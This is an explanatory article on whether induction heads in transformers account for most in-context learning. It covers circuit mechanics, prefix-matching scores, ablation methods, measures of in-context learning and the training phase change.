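# Do Induction Heads Drive In-Context Learning?

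## What induction heads are and what is claimed for them

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic found these heads in very small models and named them after inductive reasoning. Less than three months later, an overlapping group proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that induction heads, or looser versions of them, do most of the in-context learning in large language models.

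In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict or act better, with no change to its weights. For example, a user relies on it when they type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word for the model to translate. OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention to this ability in 2020. If one simple circuit produced most of it, researchers would have a mechanical explanation for what otherwise looks like learning without training.

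### Prediction, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if $p$ is one half and 2.30 nats if $p$ is one tenth. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so if a model's average loss falls by 0.4 nats, the probability it assigns to the correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.5, on a geometric average.

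The models at issue are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The final vector at each position is converted into raw scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the token probabilities. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so an early layer can use a few of them to pass information to a later layer without disturbing the rest.

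Only attention carries information from one position to another, so all in-context learning must use it. But attention may not be the whole mechanism, because MLPs can further process the information it moves. Elhage and colleagues avoided this complication by studying models with only attention layers. In such a model, the logits are, up to a rescaling, a sum of contributions from individual attention heads plus a term for the current token.

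Heads are the units of an attention layer. Several work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output of one head at that position is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The model learns the four matrices $W$ in training. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query of the current position, and $W_K x_j$ is the key of an earlier one. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is large when the query and key match well. The attention weights for one position sum to 1, and researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights.

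The formula has two parts. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the query-key or QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Because the parts are separable, an experimenter can record a head's attention weights, hold them fixed, and then change what the head writes.

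### The two-head circuit, step by step

If we treat every word as one token for simplicity, a good guess for the next token after "Mrs Dursley met Mr Potter. Mrs" is "Dursley".

In a model with a single attention layer, a head at the final "Mrs" compares that token with each earlier token. The vector at "Dursley" contains only "Dursley" and perhaps its position. If the head has learned in training that surnames often follow "Mrs", it can attend to surnames and copy them, but it can't use the preceding title to choose between "Dursley" and "Potter", because neither name's vector contains that title. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models do a lot of this crude copying. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying heads.

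A second layer solves the problem as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Dursley" now also carries "Mrs", in dimensions of its own, and the vector at "Potter" carries "Mr".
2. In a later layer, at the final "Mrs", the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mrs".
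3. The induction head forms its keys from the dimensions that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at "Dursley" is therefore "Mrs", and the key at "Potter" is "Mr". Only "Dursley" matches the query, and the head attends to it.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

Step 3 depends only on the token before the attended token, while the attended token's identity alone determines step 4. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the earlier head shapes the later one's keys. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing. The circuit stores no table of which words follow which, so it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training.

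Such a circuit can also be built without K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an alternative in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that writes each token's position into the residual stream. There the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This version also needs two layers.

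The claim that one layer is not enough also has mathematical support. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that the size of a single-layer transformer must grow at least as fast as the length of the text. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that, for sequences generated by Markov chains, two layers are also enough when the next token depends on the last several. The limits on one-layer models concern how size must grow, so they do not clearly rule out a one-layer model with hundreds of dimensions doing the task on a few hundred tokens. For trained models, the stronger evidence is that induction heads never formed in the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues.

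Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely real heads follow this description in two-layer attention-only models, and reported the result in a comment published with the 2022 paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, avoided about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens as well as one added 10 points. The description therefore accounts for almost all of the effect of the previous-token head's attention, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's unexplained, even in a very small model.

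### Finding induction heads: the prefix-matching score

Identifying a circuit from the weights is practical only in small models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The test uses random tokens because no next token is more plausible than another. On ordinary text, a crude copying head that attends to plausible next words could pass for an induction head.

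The prefix-matching score measures the first property. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives an explicit formula. The input is a start token at position 0, then $N$ random tokens, then the same $N$ tokens again. Writing $a_{t,j}$ for the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$, the score of a head is

$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}.$$

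Position $t$ is in the second copy. Position $t - N$ holds the earlier occurrence of the same token, and position $t - N + 1$ holds the token that followed it. With $N = 4$ and the words "plum seven over grey plum seven over grey" after the start token, the sum has three terms. The attention weights here are invented for illustration.

| Current token (position) | Token that followed it before (position) | Attention weight |
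|---|---|---|
| plum (5) | seven (2) | 0.9 |
| seven (6) | over (3) | 0.8 |
| over (7) | grey (4) | 0.7 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8, which marks a strong induction head. A previous-token head would score 0 on the same input, since from "plum" at position 5 it attends to "grey" at position 4. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token would also score 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position available to it would score 0.14, which is high for a head that does nothing useful. With longer sequences this score falls, to only about 0.014 at $N = 50$, the value in the speech recognition paper.

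Procedures differ in detail. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times, left out the most and least common tokens, and averaged over 10 examples. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) averages over 100 sequences of varying length. The appendix by Olsson and colleagues also contains a wording slip, which Demidov and Goswami repeat in their teaching page, *Induction* (2024). It describes attention to the tokens that "preceded" the same token in earlier repeats, which, taken literally, is the wrong token. The intended meaning is attention from each token to the tokens that directly follow its previous instance, as *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it.

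The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, while the copying score measures how far the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sample. The copying score runs from −1 to 1. Heads that score high on one measure usually score high on the other, but in models of more than 16 layers Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with good prefix matching and negative copying scores. These do not meet the definition of an induction head. Both scores are continuous, so any count of a model's induction heads depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Later work often sets no threshold and takes the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Looser definitions of an induction head have also come into use.

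### Removing a head: zero and mean ablation

To find out what a head contributes, researchers remove it from a trained model and measure how much worse the model gets. They call this ablation. Each head only adds a vector to the residual stream, so researchers can remove a head by running the model as usual and replacing that vector with another.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every text, later layers come to depend on that constant, and removing it can disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing specific to the current text. Olsson and colleagues mention this danger for MLPs, whose neurons can break when the level of their input shifts. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over many texts. This keeps the constant and removes only what varies between texts, which is closer to what researchers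 studying in-context learning want to remove.

The choice of ablation method can change the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that practice varies greatly and that the field has no consensus on which method is best. A LessWrong post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, gives a small example from a synthetic induction task. Zero ablation traced one internal feature of a model cleanly to a single head, but that attribution did not hold under mean ablation. This is only one feature in one informal experiment, but it is a reason to check which kind of ablation produced any given result.

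Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation with attention weights held fixed. They ran the model once and saved the attention weights of all heads, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the saved weights in place of new ones. This removes the head's effect on what later heads write but keeps its effect on where they attend. In the circuit described above, a previous-token head works by steering the induction head's attention, and this method preserves that steering when the head is removed. A small effect from removing a previous-token head here is therefore poor evidence that the head is unimportant.

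Two more cautions apply to any method. Removing one head at a time understates heads that do the same job, since one can cover for another. And removing many heads at once damages almost any model, so the result needs a control. The speech recognition paper, for instance, compares its top-scoring heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers. (It blocks the heads' attention to the speech part of the input and leaves the rest of their attention working, a milder intervention than full ablation.)

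### The hypothesis and its authors' grading

The hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues is that in large transformers induction heads may be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning". They did not mean literal copying alone. The thesis is that large models contain circuits with the same mechanism as the two-layer circuit, or a similar one, and that these complete patterns of the form

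$$[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B],$$

where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$ in some internal representation of the model. If $A^*$ and $B^*$ are successive words of a French sentence, and $A$ is the English equivalent of the first, such a circuit would predict the English equivalent of the second. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, and not its success on tasks shown through examples.

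The paper distinguishes a weak claim, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, from a strong claim, that they contribute the majority. The weak claim is hard to deny, because a head that copies what followed the current token the last time it appeared will improve predictions wherever text repeats itself. The dispute is about the strong claim, which is also harder to make precise. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions are very nearly additive, so it makes sense to ask what share comes from a particular group of heads. When MLPs process the heads' outputs, the effect of removing several heads is no longer the sum of the effects of removing each one, so "the majority" has no obvious definition.

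Six arguments make up the case:

1. Early in training, induction heads form in the same short period in which in-context learning improves sharply.
2. A change of architecture that makes induction heads possible, or possible earlier, shifts the improvement in in-context learning to match.
3. Removing induction heads from small models at test time greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some heads in large models that pass the strict copying test also translate or match abstract patterns.
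5. In small models the weights explain how induction heads work, and the same mechanism could naturally serve more general purposes.
6. The measurements look alike from small models to large ones, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute the majority of it, in three classes of model. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLPs, they rated it strong and causal for the first claim, and medium and causal for the second. For large models, they rated it medium for both claims; the evidence was partly correlational and partly mechanistic for the first, and correlational for the second. The small models have one to six layers. The large models range from 13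 million to 13 billion parameters, and the biggest has 40 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

The paper gives its lowest grade to its headline hypothesis, that induction heads are responsible for the majority of in-context learning in large models. It also grades each argument for this claim separately. Only the first, that induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training, earns a "medium". The paper
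 counts the change of architecture as weak evidence, the examples of abstract heads as plausibility, and the resemblance between small and large models as analogy. The account of the mechanism has no grade for this claim. Neither does ablation, the paper's most trusted method, because it had not been run on the large models. The computation needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than the size of the model.

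Olsson and colleagues call their evidence "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract, and in the introduction they describe a circumstantial case, open to many confounds and alternative hypotheses. Elsewhere in the paper they are slightly more confident, saying that their arguments together make a "relatively strong, though not conclusive" case. They published at that stage so that others could build on the results to settle the claim, and because they expected indirect evidence of this sort to become common in the field and wanted to establish a norm of reporting it.

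## Two ways of measuring in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two main ways. They either compare a model's loss late in a text with its loss near the start, or count how often the model answers correctly after a few worked examples. Olsson and colleagues base their argument mainly on the first measure.

### The token-loss difference

The first measure, the loss at each token position, goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers on 1,024-token stretches of web text and plotted the average loss at each position. The loss falls with position, steeply at first and then more and more slowly, because the model has more preceding text to draw on. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads token by token and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. LSTMs did as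 well as transformers of the same size on early tokens but worse on later ones, so the later part of the curve reflects something transformers are unusually good at.

Olsson and colleagues reduced this curve to one number. If $L_i$ is the average loss at the $i$-th token, the token-loss difference is

$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Olsson and colleagues defined the in-context learning score as $L_{500} - L_{50}$, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, though they sometimes subtract in the other order. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, introduced the name "token-loss difference" and use $L_{50} - L_{500}$, so a higher value means more in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues describe the two positions as somewhat arbitrary. The language and type of document are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end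 of the 512-token texts in their test set.

They preferred this measure to few-shot accuracy because it covers every way in which earlier text helps a model predict later text, and because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher chooses. They acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any specific behavior. They also expected it to agree roughly with few-shot accuracy, because loss correlates on average with performance on particular tasks.

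The difference can be broken down further. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a differential loss $\Delta_n$, the change in loss when a model predicts a token from the previous $n$ tokens instead of the previous $n-1$. If the statistics of the text are the same at every position, the token-loss difference is the sum of 450 such changes with the sign reversed:

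$$D = -\sum_{n=50}^{499} \Delta_n.$$

The sum starts at 50, so it leaves out whatever a model gains from its first 49 tokens of context. This omission matters because a few-shot prompt of ten short word pairs could nearly fit in those 49 tokens.

One can also split each loss into two parts, $L_i = H_i + g_i$. Here $H_i$ is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a perfect predictor, and $g_i$ is the amount by which the model falls short of one. Then

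$$D = (H_{50} - H_{500}) + (g_{50} - g_{500}).$$

The first bracket depends only on the text. The second depends on the model, but only on the difference between its shortfalls at the two positions, so the model's overall quality cancels out.

### Equal differences in unequal models

The losses in this table are invented. The probabilities are geometric averages of what the model assigns to the correct token.

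| Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference | Probability at 50 → at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.8% → 2.7% |
| Large | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 8.2% → 12.2% |
| Large, damaged | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 5.5% → 10.0% |

The large model predicts better after 49 tokens than the small one does after 499, yet both models' loss drops by 0.4 nats between those positions. The damaged model predicts worse than the intact one at both positions, but its drop in loss is 50% larger because the damage raised the loss more early in the text than late.

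Real models resemble the first two rows. In models with at least two layers, Olsson and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.15 nats before the phase change (the short stretch of training in which induction heads form) and about 0.4 nats after it. The difference then stays at that level for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. To check whether this similarity across sizes depended on the two positions chosen, they compared the loss at the last position, the 8,192nd, with the loss at various earlier positions in their full-scale models. The difference again varied only slightly with model size, and for some earlier positions it was slightly larger in the smaller models.

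Large models predict better at every position. Most of their advantage over small models arises within the first ten tokens, and after that both improve by roughly the same amount. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that larger models improve faster at early tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models know more about the world and so need less from the context, and that a reduction of 0.4 nats is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. They couldn't explain why large models' greater ability should so closely offset this greater difficulty, and called the result strange. The split above suggests one possible answer. If every model past the phase change falls about as far short of a perfect predictor at token 50 as at token 500, the difference in loss will be close to $H_{50} - H_{500}$ for all of them. This is only a conjecture, because nobody knows those two values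 for natural text.

A constant difference also doesn't show that the mechanism stays constant. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so the loss at token 500 must fall by the same amount to keep the difference at 0.4. Olsson and colleagues point out that mechanisms that form later could cause this drop at token 500.

The damaged model also has a real counterpart. In small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that are not induction heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or earlier text. When an ablation harms that knowledge, the model relies on earlier text for more tokens, so a long context makes a bigger difference.

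Loss on early tokens can also change without any damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models on sequences of only 8 tokens, and even modestly sized ones beat the largest models trained on 1,024-token sequences at predicting very early tokens, because all their capacity could go to those tokens. A change in the token-loss difference is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports both losses.

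### Few-shot accuracy

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested it on dozens of tasks under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt holds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. Few-shot accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly when given few-shot prompts. Yin and Steinhardt use a smaller, standardised version with 19 tasks and 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contains ten example pairs and one query.

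High few-shot accuracy doesn't require much in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples added 6.9 points. GPT-3 had no access to documents, so most of the 71.2% must reflect facts stored in its weights.

This matters for ablation because a drop in few-shot accuracy can have more than one cause. Suppose removing some heads lowers a model's few-shot accuracy from 71% to 60%. The examples may have stopped helping, or the model may have become worse at recalling facts. If the same ablation lowers its zero-shot accuracy from 64% to 53%, the examples still add 7 points, so worse recall is the better explanation.

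Gain over zero-shot accuracy, as a measure of in-context learning, has the same weakness as the token-loss difference because it is also a difference between two scores. An ablation that only stops a model from following instructions lowers the zero-shot score and so increases the gain. The gain also depends on how good the instruction is. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case where an instruction that presented the answer as the work of a masterful French translator produced better translations than a simple few-shot prompt. Measured against that instruction, the examples would have a negative gain. Reporting both the zero-shot and few-shot scores avoids the problem.

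Brown and colleagues found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size. The token-loss difference does not, which suggests that the two measures track different things. Some of the contrast may come from the units. In the table of invented losses, the same 0.4-nat drop in loss adds 0.9 percentage points to the small model's probability of the correct token and 4 points to the large model's, and accuracy depends on whether the correct answer ranks above the others.

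Few-shot tasks also differ in how far copying can solve them. In an extractive task, the model can find the answer in the prompt, as when it must pick the fruit from "chair, plum, shirt". An abstractive task requires an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the opposite of "hot". Lampinen and colleagues give a typical abstractive prompt, which contains "hello → bonjour" and "thank you → merci", followed by "goodbye →". At the last arrow, an induction head that matches only the current token attends to the tokens that followed the earlier arrows. It therefore raises the probability of "bonjour" and "merci", but the correct answer is "au revoir", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

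Such a head might still help a little if later layers use its output as a sign that a French word comes next, but literal copying cannot produce the answer. If induction heads drive performance on abstractive tasks, they must do so in the looser sense that Olsson and colleagues had in mind.

Classification tasks are extractive in a weaker sense. If a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", the right label for the next review is almost certainly in the prompt, but the wrong one is too, so the model still has to choose between them.

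### Recognising a task and learning one

Worked examples can show a model which familiar task to perform, or they can teach it something it didn't know. Brown and colleagues noted that either could be happening in GPT-3 and placed their tasks on a spectrum between the two. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, whereas it probably learned from the prompt how to unscramble words or use made-up ones.

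*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) provided evidence for the first kind of help. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy depended instead on the examples showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. Even labelling the examples with random English words worked much better than leaving the labels out.

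Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, then separated the two abilities. They call the first task recognition. A model that relies on it alone uses the inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ in the examples but ignores which label goes with which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. They tested three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions:

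- With correct labels, a model can use both abilities.
- With random labels drawn from the normal set, only task recognition helps.
- With abstract labels, such as 0 and 1 in place of "negative" and "positive", and no instruction, the model has to learn the mapping. The meaning of each symbol changed at random from prompt to prompt, because they had found that models associate 0 with "negative" anyway.

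Accuracy with random labels was well above chance even in the smallest models. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter versions of GPT-3 and OPT beat chance by about 10 and 5 points, respectively. Random-label accuracy barely changed as models grew or saw more examples, while accuracy with abstract labels rose in both cases. In small models, abstract-label accuracy was mostly lower than random-label accuracy, but in the largest models with 32 examples it was much higher. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Abstract-label accuracy rose less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

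These results limit the earlier finding. Most of the experiments in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters. In that range, Pan and colleagues also saw only a small gap in performance between correct and random labels. The gap widened with larger models and more examples.

A looser kind of induction head might find the example most similar to the test review and copy its label. This would often give the right answer with abstract labels, and it fits the pattern $[A^*][B^*] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$ well. With random labels, it would do no better than chance because the copied label is random. Success with random labels must therefore involve something else, such as knowledge of sentiment from training combined with a cue, possibly from copying, about which words to answer with.

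Abstract labels are thus the better test of the looser induction hypothesis, but an imperfect one. Pan and colleagues note that a model might recognise sentiment as a familiar concept and only learn new names for its two values, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. They also tested only classification, where the answer is one of a few labels.

A single score, such as few-shot accuracy with correct labels, can hide changes in the two abilities because it may hardly change if one improves while the other declines. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through training and found that they compete, and that the model's in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

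### The case for a broad notion

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on few-shot tasks. They count as in-context learning any case in which context non-trivially reduces loss on later predictions. "Non-trivially" has a precise meaning: the best possible predictor with access to all observations so far must do better than the best possible one that sees only the current observation $o_t$ and its position $t$,

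$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1, \ldots, o_t))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t, t))\big].$$

(The inequality is reversed in the paper, which contradicts its statement that lower loss is better.) For a language model, this definition excludes knowing which word usually follows the current one. It includes following an instruction, continuing a series of numbers and keeping to the topic of an article. It even includes making a verb agree with its subject across an intervening clause, which very simple neural networks could do in 1991.

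On this view, few-shot learning is a narrow special case in which the useful structure in the context is a series of parallel pairs. Lampinen and colleagues cite the measure used by Kaplan and by Olsson and colleagues as one that captures the whole range of in-context learning. Their main argument for studying the different kinds together is that they may share mechanisms. For instance, a model might first acquire copying circuits because single words recur in ordinary text, and later use them for more complex tasks. Different kinds of in-context learning might also interfere with one another, which a researcher who studies only one kind would miss.

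They anticipate the objection that such a broad definition makes the term meaningless. They reply that most people would agree a model learns something if it reads a new definition in the prompt and then uses it to answer questions. A model does something only slightly different when it reads about unfamiliar characters and uses what it read to work out whom a later pronoun refers to.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the word "learning", but it gives less support to the claim that one mechanism performs most in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues themselves stress that a model can be good at one kind of in-context learning, such as telling the two senses of "bank" apart, without generalising to more interesting kinds. A broader definition covers more varied abilities, so there is less reason to expect a single explanation.

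### Which claims each measure can test

Testing the hypothesis that induction heads perform the majority of in-context learning requires a measure of the total, and the token-loss difference provides one. If ablation changes the difference from $D$ to $D'$, the heads' share is $(D - D')/D$. Suppose that removing induction heads from the large model in the table leaves the loss at token 50 at 2.5 and raises the loss at token 500 from 2.1 to 2.4. The difference drops from 0.4 to 0.1, so the heads' share is 75%. By the same formula, whatever was removed from the damaged model had a share of −50%. The formula is informative only when ablation leaves the early loss roughly unchanged.

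Even if the 75% figure were sound, it would describe average text, where names and phrases often recur. Olsson and colleagues observe that abilities people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would barely show on a curve of average loss. Induction heads could therefore cause most of the token-loss difference without contributing to a model's ability to add numbers after seeing examples.

The token-loss difference by itself also cannot distinguish literal copying from the looser kind, since both lower the loss on later tokens. One way around this, used in a later training experiment, is to recompute the difference on only the tokens that copying cannot predict.

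Few-shot accuracy is the right measure for a different claim, that induction heads explain the few-shot learning GPT-3 made famous. It lets a researcher choose tasks that literal copying can't solve, or labels whose meaning the model can't already know. But it can't refute the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues, who explicitly defined in-context learning in terms of loss at later tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found ablations that affect one measure much more than the other, and both results could be correct.

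## Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form in the same short period in which the token-loss difference jumps. They rate this as the strongest evidence for their claim about large models.

### The phase change

The models belong to four series: small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, full-scale models, and small models with a modified architecture. Olsson and colleagues trained the small models on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each, about one every 50 million tokens. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, at intervals that doubled each time.

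In models with two or more layers, four changes occur in one window, which they place at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For a large model, this is 1–2% of the way through training. (Their notes on the small models give an earlier window, about 1 to 3 billion tokens.)

- The token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.
- The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly, which means that induction heads are forming.
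- The curve of average loss has a small bump, where the loss falls more steeply than it does just before or after.
- The model's predictions begin to change in a new direction.

To detect the last of these, Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's losses on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists of losses vary most. On a plot with those two axes, a model's training traces a path that turns sharply during the window.

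The bump is small, but most new abilities barely show on a curve of average loss, so even a small bump implies that many predictions changed. The jump in the token-loss difference also doesn't depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the window, loss largely stops falling with position at around the 50th token, but afterwards it keeps falling well beyond that point.

Unlike the deeper models, one-layer models form no induction heads, their token-loss difference never rises much, and their loss curve has no bump. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separate from the one-layer curve during the phase change.

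The training schedule can't be the whole cause of the change either, because the one-layer models show no phase change. For the small models, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens. The rise ended within their phase-change window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, which may have influenced the timing. The only other scheduled change came at about 5 billion tokens, after their phase change.

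### Which predictions change

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions at the start and end of the phase change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the differences were on tokens that recur in the passage. "The Dursleys" appears several times, and the model became much better at predicting its last token, "leys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley" again.

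The error is more informative than the improvement because an induction head makes exactly this mistake. Many kinds of progress could make "leys" easier to predict, but simply becoming better at using context would not explain why the model got worse at "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the passage is only an anecdote. For small models, they also systematically compared losses on their 10,000 tokens and found that removing an induction head shifts the losses in the opposite direction to the phase change. This links induction heads to the phase change as a whole, at least in small models. The Harry Potter tokens, however, are cases of literal copying, so they don't show whether the looser kind of induction appears at the same time.

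### From timing to cause

The argument from timing to the strong claim has four steps:

1. In many models, induction heads form in the same window in which in-context learning jumps.
2. Two such sharp changes would hardly coincide in so many models by chance, so something connects them.
3. The simplest connection is that induction heads cause the jump.
4. More than 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window, so induction heads perform about that share of it.

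The full-scale models' snapshots are too far apart to show precisely whether induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. These models initially trained on about a million tokens per step, so their snapshots near the window fall at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and those of the two largest models are even further apart. At most one or two of these snapshots lie in the window, so induction heads and in-context learning could appear a billion tokens apart and still seem simultaneous. The small models' snapshots are close enough together to make the coincidence convincing.

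The 34 models are also not independent cases. Olsson and colleagues trained each one once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so one unusual stretch of text could in principle have triggered both changes in all of them. The researchers partly addressed this concern by training some small models on a different dataset, made up only of books, and they saw the same phase change.

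A later study makes chance a much less plausible explanation. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) examined how well language models predict human reading times, and tracked both prefix matching and token-loss difference during training. It used small GPT-2 models trained for the study and three models from Pythia, a family of open models published with snapshots from throughout training. In the two-layer GPT-2 model, prefix matching jumped between 32 and 64 million tokens, and in the same interval the token-loss difference began to diverge from that of a one-layer model. In the Pythia models, both changes came between 1 and 2 billion tokens. The two changes therefore coincided in both families, even though Pythia reached them after about 30 times as many tokens.

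### A common cause

The two changes must be connected somehow, but induction heads need not cause the jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine layers, with one head writing to the residual stream and a later head reading the result. This ability would make induction heads possible, but it could also make possible other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning.

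The one-layer exception doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since a model with one attention layer can't combine attention layers at all. The problem is worse in large models, which have many more heads and so can form combinations that a small model can't. Above some size, other combinations of heads might account for more of the jump than induction heads do, which Olsson and colleagues consider the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis.

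There is some evidence that other heads form at around the same time. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, as did successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. They complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by attending to "Mary" and copying it, which is in-context learning by any broad definition.

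This makes a common cause more plausible but does not establish one. Tigges and colleagues did not measure how much these heads add to the token-loss difference. Induction heads also support the task that name-mover heads complete, so the name-movers may partly depend on them. Specialised heads also do not all form at once. In the Pythia models, Aoyama and Wilcox found that heads that link a word to its grammatical parent appeared at about 0.5 billion tokens, well before induction heads. But a head may be able to do this without combining layers. If so, the common-cause explanation would not predict that it forms during the phase change.

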